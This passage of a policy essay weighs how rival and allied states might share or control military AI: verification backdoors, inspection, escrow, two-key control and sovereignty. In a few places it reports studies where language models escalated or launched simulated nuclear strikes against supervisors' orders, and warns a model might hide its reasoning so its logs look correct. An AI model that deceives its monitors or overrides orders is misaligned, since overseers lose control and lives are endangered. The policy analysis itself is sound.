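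The rankings are based on the researchers' judgement, not experiments, and the paper does not try to measure the benefits of cooperation. RAND, by contrast, suggests that the United States would be safer discussing risk management and incident reporting and avoiding technical matters altogether, which would exclude verification tools. RAND's rule is easier to follow, but if the two governments ever want a treaty on military AI, they will need verification tools that both of them trust, and such tools take years to develop.

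American and Soviet scientists set a precedent for joint development in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. The two governments had signed a treaty limiting underground tests in 1974 but had not ratified it, and they disagreed about how to measure the size of an explosion. The experiment helped to settle the disagreement, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

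The ranking also needs adjusting for weapons, because Bucknall and colleagues write about AI safety in general. In a weapon, safety and performance can be almost impossible to separate. If target-recognition software stops mistaking buses for missile launchers, it endangers fewer civilians and wastes fewer shells. Safety code resembles the early nuclear locks only when it doesn't make the weapon more effective, as with a routine that requires an officer's approval or records every decision.

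### A backdoor in the inspection tool

If Chinese and American engineers build an inspection tool together, either team could hide a flaw that makes the tool report compliance when its own country is cheating. Bucknall and colleagues call this a "verification backdoor". A tool with such a flaw would be worse than no tool, because the other side would become less vigilant.

Their remedy is to develop the tool in the open. Anyone could read the source code, and the two governments would pay large bounties to people who found flaws. Planting a flaw would then be much riskier, since its discovery would embarrass the culprit internationally.

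A bounty may not work if an intelligence service finds the flaw, because keeping it secret could be worth more to its government than any bounty. Each country should also make its own reproducible build of the tool, in case someone has rigged a compiler.

For physical instruments, the two sides could use a pair of devices, one from each country, and accept a result only when both devices agreed. China could rig its own device to hide Chinese cheating, but the American one would still give the correct reading. The host country would also want to examine the visitor's device, in case it was recording more than the treaty allowed. The Open Skies Treaty addressed a similar worry about surveillance flights by limiting the aircraft to certified sensors of a fixed resolution and letting the observed country inspect the aircraft before take-off. Despite these procedures, the United States left the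 treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

### When a safer rival is a stronger one

Some invented numbers help to show what the argument over sharing turns on. Suppose a rival's AI weapons have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that would do the owner of a safeguard 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is

0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units a year.

If the owner shares a safeguard that halves the risk, the expected harm to the owner falls from 10 units a year to 5. Suppose the safeguard also reveals something that improves the rival's weapons, and this adds 3 units of expected harm a year. Sharing still leaves the owner better off by 2 units a year.

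But the rival may respond to safer weapons by fielding more of them. If it fields twice as many, and each has half the old risk, the expected harm is back at

2 × 0.005 × 1,000 = 10 units a year.

The gain has vanished, and the owner is still losing 3 units through the leak. More generally, if the rival fields k times as many systems as before, the owner's net gain is

10 − 5k − 3 = 7 − 5k.

The net gain reaches zero when k is 1.4, so an increase of only 40 per cent in the number of systems the rival fields would cancel the benefit. If a better safeguard removed 90 per cent of the risk, the net gain would be 7 − k, and the rival could field almost seven times as many systems before sharing left the owner worse off.

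Supporters of sharing can reply that states don't decide how many weapons to build by looking at accident rates. The Soviet arsenal grew enormously in the 1960s and 1970s, and nobody attributes that growth to coded locks. A rival determined to field 10,000 armed drones will field them anyway, and everyone is better off if the drones have a decent safeguard. Supporters can also argue that secrets leak or go out of date. If the rival would have discovered the same technique within two years, the owner loses 6 units in total by sharing it, while a safeguard the rival keeps for ten years saves 50 units.

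The last argument works only if the rival would have found the technique by itself but not the safeguard, and a country with good engineers would probably find both. The reply about numbers is also weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons. Unreliability is one of the main things that keeps armed forces from giving AI more authority, and it was part of Anthropic's case for refusing to let Claude carry out lethal autonomous warfare. If a shared safeguard made a rival's AI reliable, the rival could well deploy more systems and give them more authority.

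The estimate of harm deserves as much scrutiny as the other numbers. An accident with a rival's supply software would mostly hurt the rival, so a calculation that counted only the owner's losses would put the harm near zero and favor withholding the safeguard. An accident with software that warns of a missile attack could kill millions of people in both countries. If the harm were 100,000 units, halving the risk would prevent an expected 500 units of harm a year, and the 3 units lost to a leak would hardly matter.

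The case for sharing safety code with a rival is strongest when an accident could start a war and the safeguard makes the weapon slower or more restrained. A rule that two officers must confirm a launch warning meets both conditions, but a method of making a recogniser more accurate in fog meets neither, even if its developers call it a safety feature.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

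American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Bucknall and colleagues say the two leaders also agreed not to integrate AI into nuclear command and control. The quoted wording is narrower, because it would allow AI to analyse radar data or recommend a response as long as a person made the decision.

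Xi proposed working together on AI again when he met Trump in South Korea in October 2025, but the White House's response was unclear, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025). By July 2026 the two governments were planning an official dialogue. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators suspected the Americans wanted the dialogue out of fear that China was pulling ahead, and expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway.

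At a summit in Washington that September, the governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel to report AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that the American one calls AI "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Neither quoted passage defines an incident, so it is unclear whether a drone that strayed over a border because of a software fault would count.

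A good model for the channel is the 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each government promised to maintain its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launch, and to notify the other at once of any accident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. Neither had to show the other how its safeguards worked.

Trump set limits on cooperation at the same summit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that he would not slow American development or open it to China. He was also reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

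Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more forthcoming, saying he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). This is close to the evaluation work that Bucknall and colleagues consider difficult, though that depends on what is shared. A checklist of what to test before releasing a model is a protocol, while the prompts that get the most out of a model in a cyberattack test are closer to a weapon. According to the September statements, another round of the dialogue would take place in November, but no public account of one seems to have appeared by early December.

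Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but made no specific promise about military operations.

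A spoken understanding between two presidents still has some value, particularly if their generals hear about it. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Nor has either explained which operations count as major. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. The two governments could work on such scenarios together without sharing any code.

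Their armed forces also held talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November about crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November about unsafe encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly because American officials disagree about it. These talks cover ships and aircraft in general, but they may be the most practical place to raise AI, since a captain who meets an uncrewed vessel needs to know how it will react and whom to call.

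All of this fits RAND's advice fairly well. The governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, and their public statements do not mention exchanging safety code or inspecting each other's systems.

### Why a safety claim is hard to prove to a rival

When one state tells another that its weapons are safe, the other has good reason to doubt it. Neutron measurements settled one such doubt during the Cold War. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so they emitted neutrons in different patterns, and inspectors could tell them apart without opening the canister.

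A neutron detector worked because the banned feature had a physical effect that the Soviet Union could not easily fake or hide. Model weights have no comparable effect. Weights that make a drone hold its fire can take up the same file size, run on the same kind of chip and draw the same power as weights that make it shoot.

Suppose China claimed that none of its armed drones could fire without an officer's approval. The approval step would probably be in conventional code, which inspectors can read. To believe the claim, American inspectors would need to see the code that connects the model to the weapon, and the configuration, since a single setting might switch the approval step off. They would also need evidence that the drones in service run the software they had inspected. Finally, they would want records from past operations to check that officers took long enough to make a real decision,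 since the code would accept approvals even if an officer gave each one within a second.

China would want to see the same things from the United States. The records would reveal each side's tactics, and the software might contain weaknesses that the other side could exploit. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that many agreements fail because inspections thorough enough to catch a cheat can also reveal enough to make the honest side less secure.

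Cryptography can reduce how much each country has to reveal. Each could give the other a checksum of its approved software, which identifies the exact version without revealing its contents. A sealed computer could then run the software on test scenarios supplied by the rival and release only the scores. Bucknall and colleagues mention early versions of such private testing. Attestation by a chip in a drone could show that the drone runs the tested version, if both sides trusted the chip.

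These methods would be better at catching honest mistakes than at catching a deliberate backdoor. Help Net Security also raises the possibility that a model conceals its own reasoning. Its logs and its messages to an allied command system could look correct while it prepared a strike nobody had ordered.

A drone unit could also cheat quickly, by replacing its software a few minutes after inspectors left. Cheating on the 1987 treaty would have taken longer. American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out of its gate, so the Soviet Union would have needed another factory.

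Help Net Security suggests starting with computing power, which outsiders can measure. Monitors could track how much computing each country devotes to military AI, roughly as inspectors now track nuclear material. This could support a limit on very large training runs, because big data centres need a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. However, it would be of little use for judging safety, because the same amount of computing can produce a safe model or an unsafe one. It would also miss a drone's recognition model, which needs too little computing to notice.

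Researchers can study some dangers of military AI without inspecting anything secret. In one study, they put five off-the-shelf language models, including GPT-4, in charge of countries in simulated crises, and all five tended to escalate. In a later study of twelve newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Those models are now old, and simulations give only a rough idea of how a model would behave in a real headquarters. But American and Chinese researchers could repeat the tests on current public models and compare the results without either government revealing what its own forces use.

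The nuclear locks also suggest that a country does not always need proof that its rival has adopted a safety measure. The United States never inspected Soviet locks and did not need to, because Soviet leaders wanted control of their own weapons at least as much as Washington wanted them to have it. A state has to verify a promise when its rival would gain by breaking it, as with a limit on the number of drones. But a routine that stops a drone from attacking its own side or starting an unwanted war is useful mainly to the country that installs it. Washington would therefore lose very little by publishing the design of such a routine, even if it never learned whether Beijing had adopted it.

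## Which arrangements let states share a system and keep control?

Allies can agree on more than rivals can, because each expects to need the other again. The supplier still wants to protect its secrets and have some say over how its ally uses the system. The recipient wants the system to keep working after a quarrel and wants to be able to change it. Governments have several ways to reconcile these aims, most of which predate military AI.

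### A copy at home and a key in escrow

The simplest arrangement is a local copy. In November 2025 NATO's communications agency signed a contract with Google Cloud for an air-gapped cloud with AI tools, to serve the alliance's analysis and training centre in Poland. NATO has also installed Palantir's Maven at its headquarters in Brunssum in the Netherlands and at its supreme command in Belgium, according to Antena 3's *Țările europene din NATO vor să devină „suverane AI” față de SUA*. A local copy protects the recipient from a sudden switch-off, but the recipient has to pay for the computers and staff.

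The recipient may still not know how well the system works. The British trade association techUK argues that the customer's ability to evaluate a system under real operating conditions, not the location of data and computers, decides who has control. This slightly overstates the case, because a ministry could evaluate a hosted model perfectly and still lose access to it overnight. But a ministry also has little control over a system if it holds a copy it can't evaluate.

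Escrow offers some protection against a supplier that stops supporting its product. A third party holds the source code, weights and training files in confidence, and releases them to the recipient only if a stated event occurs, such as the supplier's bankruptcy or refusal to provide updates.

There seems to be no public example of a state holding a foreign military model in escrow, but a civilian case shows one possible obstacle. In 2005 North Carolina required makers of voting machines to deposit their source code, build scripts and documentation with an independent agent. The manufacturer Diebold asked a court to protect it from the rule, lost, and withdrew from the state that December. It said it could not deposit code that belonged to other companies, such as Microsoft's Windows, which ran on its machines. A supplier of military AI could have the same problem with licensed training data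 or with footage that belongs to its government.

Escrow between states also needs someone to decide when to release the deposit. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this for nuclear fuel. Since 2019 it has kept up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, for sale to member states that lose their normal supply and can't buy elsewhere. Buyers must have a satisfactory inspection record. The arrangement is credible because the fuel is outside the usual suppliers' territory and the agency published the conditions in advance.

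For an AI model, the recipient could keep the weights on its own computers in encrypted form, so that only the key would need a custodian. A method called secret sharing avoids having to trust one custodian completely. Suppose the key is the number 7. The supplier picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

y = 7 + 3x.

The supplier keeps the point (1, 10) and gives (2, 13) to the recipient and (3, 16) to a neutral custodian. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read off the key where x is zero. One of them alone can't, because infinitely many lines pass through any one point. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key. The recipient and the custodian can therefore unlock the model without the supplier, but the recipient can't do it alone.

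The escrow custodian would have to be outside the supplier state, or that state's government could forbid the custodian to cooperate. The government would also have to license the release of the model's weights in advance. It might well refuse, because it could never take the weights back and would be agreeing to lose control of them during a dispute. Escrow is therefore more realistic for a drone's recognition model than for a leading language model.

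The deposit also has to be complete and current. A recipient should rehearse a release every year by having its engineers run and retrain the deposited model under the custodian's supervision. Otherwise the recipient may discover a missing file only during a war.

### Two keys for one missile

Between 1958 and 1963 the Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor nuclear missiles from bases in eastern England. An agreement of February 1958 required the two governments to decide jointly on any launch. The United States kept ownership and custody of the warheads. A British officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead.

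Each government therefore had a veto. Britain could be sure that nobody would launch the missiles from Lincolnshire without its consent, and the United States had not given another country an independent nuclear weapon. But neither could make the other turn its key, so Britain could not count on the missiles in a war that the United States wanted to avoid.

Physical control can also cost more than a promise. When American cruise missiles arrived in Britain in 1983, the British government relied on an understanding that the two countries would jointly decide whether to use them. Ministers said that Britain could have had a second key, but only if it bought the missiles.

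For AI, two-key control works best for updates. The approving authority and the supplier would both have to sign each tested version before the drones could run it, so neither could change the software alone. A delay is usually tolerable because the drones can keep running the old version.

Two keys for every use would be much more restrictive. A supplier that had to approve each new purpose would have the sort of veto the Pentagon refused to give Anthropic. If each side approved 95 per cent of legitimate requests, and their refusals were unrelated, only

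0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90 per cent

would go ahead. A state might accept that for a system that can start a war, but hardly for one that plans supply convoys.

The Thor arrangement also depended on American custody of the warheads. A recipient that has readable weights and its own computers can write new software that runs the model without the supplier's key. Two-key control over use therefore requires a sealed or hosted model.

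### A fighter that each partner can change

Britain, Italy and Japan launched the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) in December 2022 to build a fighter together by 2035. They signed a treaty a year later, and the programme's headquarters is in Britain, according to the UK government. The treaty text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists "supporting national sovereignty and freedom of action" among its aims.

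Italy, Japan and the UK have equal rights and invest on equal terms, according to Marrone (2025), in *The New Partnership among Italy, Japan and the UK on the Global*. They have also adopted two principles, Freedom of Action and Freedom of Modification, under which each country should be able to operate and alter its own aircraft without asking the others. Israel negotiated similar freedom for its F-35s, but these three countries agreed on it before they designed the aircraft. A witness told the UK Parliament that the design would allow more modification than earlier generations of aircraft and make step-by-step upgrades easier.

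The aircraft won't enter service for years, so nobody knows how well these principles will hold up. A country can use a right to modify only if it has the technical information, and in April 2025 Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, complained that Britain was not sharing its technology fully with the other two countries. The aircraft will need millions of lines of code, which an industry figure quoted by Airforce Technology called "a big delivery risk". The Italian defence ministry's estimate of Italy's development costs has also roughly tripled since 2021, to €18.6 billion in early 2026.

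A more mundane difficulty is that companies and countries use even basic words such as "cloud", "service" and "system" to mean different things, according to techUK's *Defence capability through international partnerships*, an account of a July 2026 discussion that included GCAP officials. Agreeing on definitions takes many in-person meetings.

Separately modified versions of a jointly developed AI model would be harder to combine than versions of ordinary software. Italy can often copy a radar routine that Japan has rewritten into its own version of the code. But if the two countries each fine-tune a shared image-recognition model for a year, they will have two different sets of weights, and combining them may lose some of what each model learned. The partners could limit this loss by exchanging labelled pictures as well as weights, so that each can retrain its own model on all the partners'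 examples. They would still have to test every national version separately.

### Suppliers that can replace one another

The Pentagon turned to other companies after its dispute with Anthropic, and NATO wants to be able to do the same. Antena 3 reports that Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads the alliance's modernisation, wants companies to build on open systems so that allies can switch suppliers.

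Britain is paying for some of this work. On 2 December 2026 it announced the first two contracts from a £180 million programme for British AI companies, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. One winner, Arondite, will help the Ministry of Defence integrate "open, secure and modular AI". Changing models becomes easier if a domestic company owns the software between the models and the weapons, and that software accepts any model.

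Having several suppliers helps less if they share a government. Suppose that over five years each company has a 10 per cent chance of dropping out for its own reasons, and each supplier state has a 3 per cent chance of ordering all its companies to stop. These figures are invented. With n American suppliers, the chance of losing all of them is

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.1ⁿ.

That is 12.7 per cent with one supplier, 4.0 per cent with two and 3.1 per cent with three. A fourth would make almost no difference. One American and one French supplier would do better than three American ones, because the chance of losing both is

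0.127 × 0.127 ≈ 1.6 per cent.

This assumes that the French company doesn't itself depend on American computers, which it may.

A second supplier also helps a ministry notice what Gupta calls a "soft kill switch". The supplier's government might have the supplier slow down a hosted service, make it slightly less accurate or replace it with an older version, and the supplier could blame technical trouble. A ministry that regularly gave the same pictures to two models would notice if one suddenly got worse.

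The ministry has to test and approve every model it might switch to, because an untested reserve is of little use. It also has to rewrite prompts that suit one model but not another.

### A model of one's own

Switzerland showed in September 2025 what a small, rich country can build for itself. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters in its larger version, along with its training data and code. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. By the estimate used for the Biden administration's rule on model weights, that took

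6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ calculations,

roughly a sixteenth of the level at which the rule would have applied. Apertus is a real model that anyone can inspect, but it was far from the frontier even when it was new, and its makers trained it on American Nvidia chips.

In January 2026 France's defence ministry announced a framework agreement for its armed forces to use models from the French company Mistral on French infrastructure. Mistral had agreed in 2025 to develop military AI with the German company Helsing, according to IBTimes UK's *Why OpenAI And Anthropic Have Suddenly Become NATO's Most Powerful New Weapons*. The French government can now put pressure on Mistral, as the US government can on Anthropic, so Germany still has to trust France if it relies on Mistral.

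Britain is also considering its own AI model. In October 2026, the government's Council for Science and Technology warned that the country could become a "high-value AI customer" with no influence over the technology, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026). The council suggested exploring a publicly governed British model while keeping access to the most advanced systems from abroad.

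A national model gives a state the most control over training and updates, but shifts its dependence to chip suppliers. Gupta reports that the Indian government's AI programme has installed more than 38,000 processors, all of them foreign. Processors keep working even if the exporter stops selling them, so a government can build up a stock, but it may still struggle to expand or replace that stock.

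Domestic companies can also be sold to foreign buyers. Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014, and the winners of Britain's new contracts will keep the intellectual property they create. British law now lets ministers block a sale on national security grounds, but a ministry would be safer if its contract also gave it a permanent copy of the weights and training code.

### Weights that anyone can download

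Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but its terms of use prohibited military applications. In June 2024 researchers from Chinese institutions, including two under the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a tool meant to help with intelligence and operational decisions. Reuters reported on 1 November 2024 that they had built it from an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters and trained it further on about 100,000 military dialogue records. Meta said the researchers had no permission, and Reuters could not establish whether the army had put the tool into service.

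Three days later, Meta announced that American defence and security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. It made a similar exception for Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In September 2025 it extended access to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the institutions of NATO and the European Union. By then, contractors had begun adapting the model. Scale AI, for example, had fine-tuned a version for planning operations and identifying an enemy's weaknesses.

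These permissions gave the allies a legal right, but the Chinese researchers already had the same files. An open release cannot favour an ally, because everybody can download the same weights and the licence restrains only people who respect it. Until November 2024, Meta's terms barred a British ministry from building a tool like ChatBIT, which researchers connected to the Chinese army had already built.

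A supplier can still help an ally in other ways, such as sending engineers, sharing private training data or providing the weights a few months before the public release. Before publishing a model, it can also consider how much a rival would gain. If China already has an open model as good as Kimi K3, a weaker American one would do little for its army, but a model well ahead of anything in China would help it much more.

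The recipient no longer needs to fear a veto, because once a ministry has downloaded the weights, neither the company nor its government can switch them off. The ministry can also fine-tune them as it likes. Meta could accuse the ministry of breaking the licence, but would need a court to enforce it. However, the ministry has no claim on the next version, which the publisher may keep closed. An enemy can also design attacks against the same base model, and the weights may still contain a backdoor.

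### How much independence is enough?

British politicians and advisers argued about this for much of 2026. In April, Lord Robertson, a former NATO secretary general who chairs a House of Lords committee, said Britain's high military dependence on the United States was "no longer tenable", according to Chatham House's *Lord Robertson*. A House of Commons committee later warned that Britain might not be able to rely even on its allies for technology, according to the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*.

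In September Phil Tinline was more optimistic in Chatham House's *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch* (2026). Tinline accepts that using the most advanced American technology reduces sovereignty, but argues that Britain can develop military AI without giving up its autonomy or the alliance. The government also seems to want both. That month it announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy, a few weeks after signing its agreement with Ukraine. Cole and Wilkinson expect the reliance on American technology to continue.

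Other middle powers have fewer options. Gupta argues that a country can align itself with Washington or Beijing, buy from several suppliers or build at home, and that each course leaves it dependent in a different way. The kind of dependence matters, because a country that has trained its own model on foreign chips can keep using it for years after a cut-off, while one that uses a hosted model may lose access within hours. The June 2026 order came less than two weeks after Anthropic had offered Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026).

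According to the Carnegie analysis, the right strategy depends on how fast AI advances and how large the gap is between the best systems and open or cheap ones. If the gap is small, a ministry loses little by using an open model. If it is large and growing, the United States will have both the means and the motive to restrict access. Carnegie therefore advises countries to find something in the AI supply chain that Washington needs from them. In PoliticsHome, the political scientist Henry Farrell similarly advises smaller powers to find leverage and alternative sources of supply. The Netherlands has leverage because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Most countries have nothing comparable, and a country that used such leverage would also hurt its own exporters.

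At NATO Edge, a conference in Izmir in November 2026, a representative of an American company told AFP that states don't need to be completely sovereign, "but sovereign enough" (The Times of Israel, *Integrating AI into defense, states seek delicate balance between armies and industry*). The speaker was anonymous and had an interest in reassuring foreign customers, but the view is sensible, since even the United States depends on chips from Taiwan. Brookings (2026) also concludes that no country can separate itself entirely from the research, supply chains and data AI relies on.

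The difficulty is deciding what "enough" means. Vandier's answer for the short term is that Europeans should own their data and decide whom to share them with. That protects secrets, but it doesn't keep a model running. A more demanding test would compare two periods for each military task. Let U be the time a system stays useful after a cut-off, and R the time the state needs to replace or update it. The state is independent enough for that task if

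U > R.

A hosted model with no tested substitute fails, because U is zero. If a recogniser stays useful for three months, until the enemy changes its camouflage, a ministry that can retrain it in three weeks passes, while one that has a sealed copy and would need a year to build a replacement fails. A state can use the test to decide which tasks it can't do without, spend its money on those, and accept dependence in areas such as payroll.

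### The price of going alone

Critics of digital sovereignty reply that independence also has military disadvantages. NYU DRI's *The Sovereignty Trap and Other Lessons* describes a discussion in which participants worried that countries trying to build everything themselves could lose a decade recreating what others already have. They thought Europe would do better to adopt existing AI quickly and build on its strengths in telecommunications, robotics and manufacturing.

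Hindustan Times' *Why everybody hates Palantir* similarly warns that a backlash against Palantir could deprive Britain of useful software. The armed forces use the company's products to work out which aircraft is nearest to a target and how much ammunition it has. A British replacement that did this badly would also put soldiers at risk, every day rather than only after a dispute with the United States.

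Some simple arithmetic supports the critics up to a point. If a national system does 80 per cent of what a foreign one does, and a cut-off would leave the ministry with nothing, the foreign system is better on average unless the chance of a cut-off exceeds 20 per cent. But a cut-off is most likely to come during a political crisis, when the ministry can least afford it. Keeping the weaker system in reserve avoids most of the loss. With a 5 per cent chance of a cut-off, the ministry could expect

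0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 99 per cent

of the foreign system's performance. It would have to pay for both and keep its staff practised on the reserve.

Independence can also make it harder for allies to fight together. NATO has 32 members. If each had its own system and connected it separately to all the others, the alliance would need

32 × 31 / 2 = 496 connections.

With a common standard, NATO would need 32 interfaces, one for each member. Buying one American platform is the quickest way to get a standard, but ECFR's *NATO's digital arsenal* points out that whoever defines the standard will control how allies operate and upgrade their forces. An open standard that the members own jointly would avoid much of this conflict, though it would take longer to agree on. The countries that want to replace Palantir should probably start with an open standard, because it would let them change suppliers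 one at a time without losing contact with the rest of the alliance.

A ministry could combine these arrangements, for example by running a sealed foreign model, requiring two signatures on its updates and keeping an open-weight model ready as a substitute.

| Arrangement | What the supplier keeps | Risks it removes for the recipient | Risks it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local copy | The weights, if the copy is sealed, and control of new versions | Sudden switch-off and unannounced replacement | Ageing, built-in limits, a backdoor from before delivery |
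| Escrow | Its secrets, until a release | Loss of support after a bankruptcy or refusal, if the deposit is usable | Disputes over release, missing or old files, flaws already in the model |
| Joint development with a right to modify | A share of the technology and of decisions | Another state's veto over national changes | High cost, partners that withhold information, diverging versions |
| Two-key control | A veto over updates or use | Changes or use without the recipient's consent | Deadlock and delay; a supplier veto when the system is needed |
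| Several interchangeable suppliers | Each keeps its own model | One company's refusal, failure or quiet loss of quality | An order from a government they share, repeated testing |
| National model | Nothing abroad, apart from the chip trade | A foreign veto over the model and its updates | Weaker performance, scarce chips, sale of the company |
| Open-weight model | Control over whether to publish a successor | Switch-off, recall and limits on retraining | Hidden backdoors, enemies with the same weights, no promised successor |
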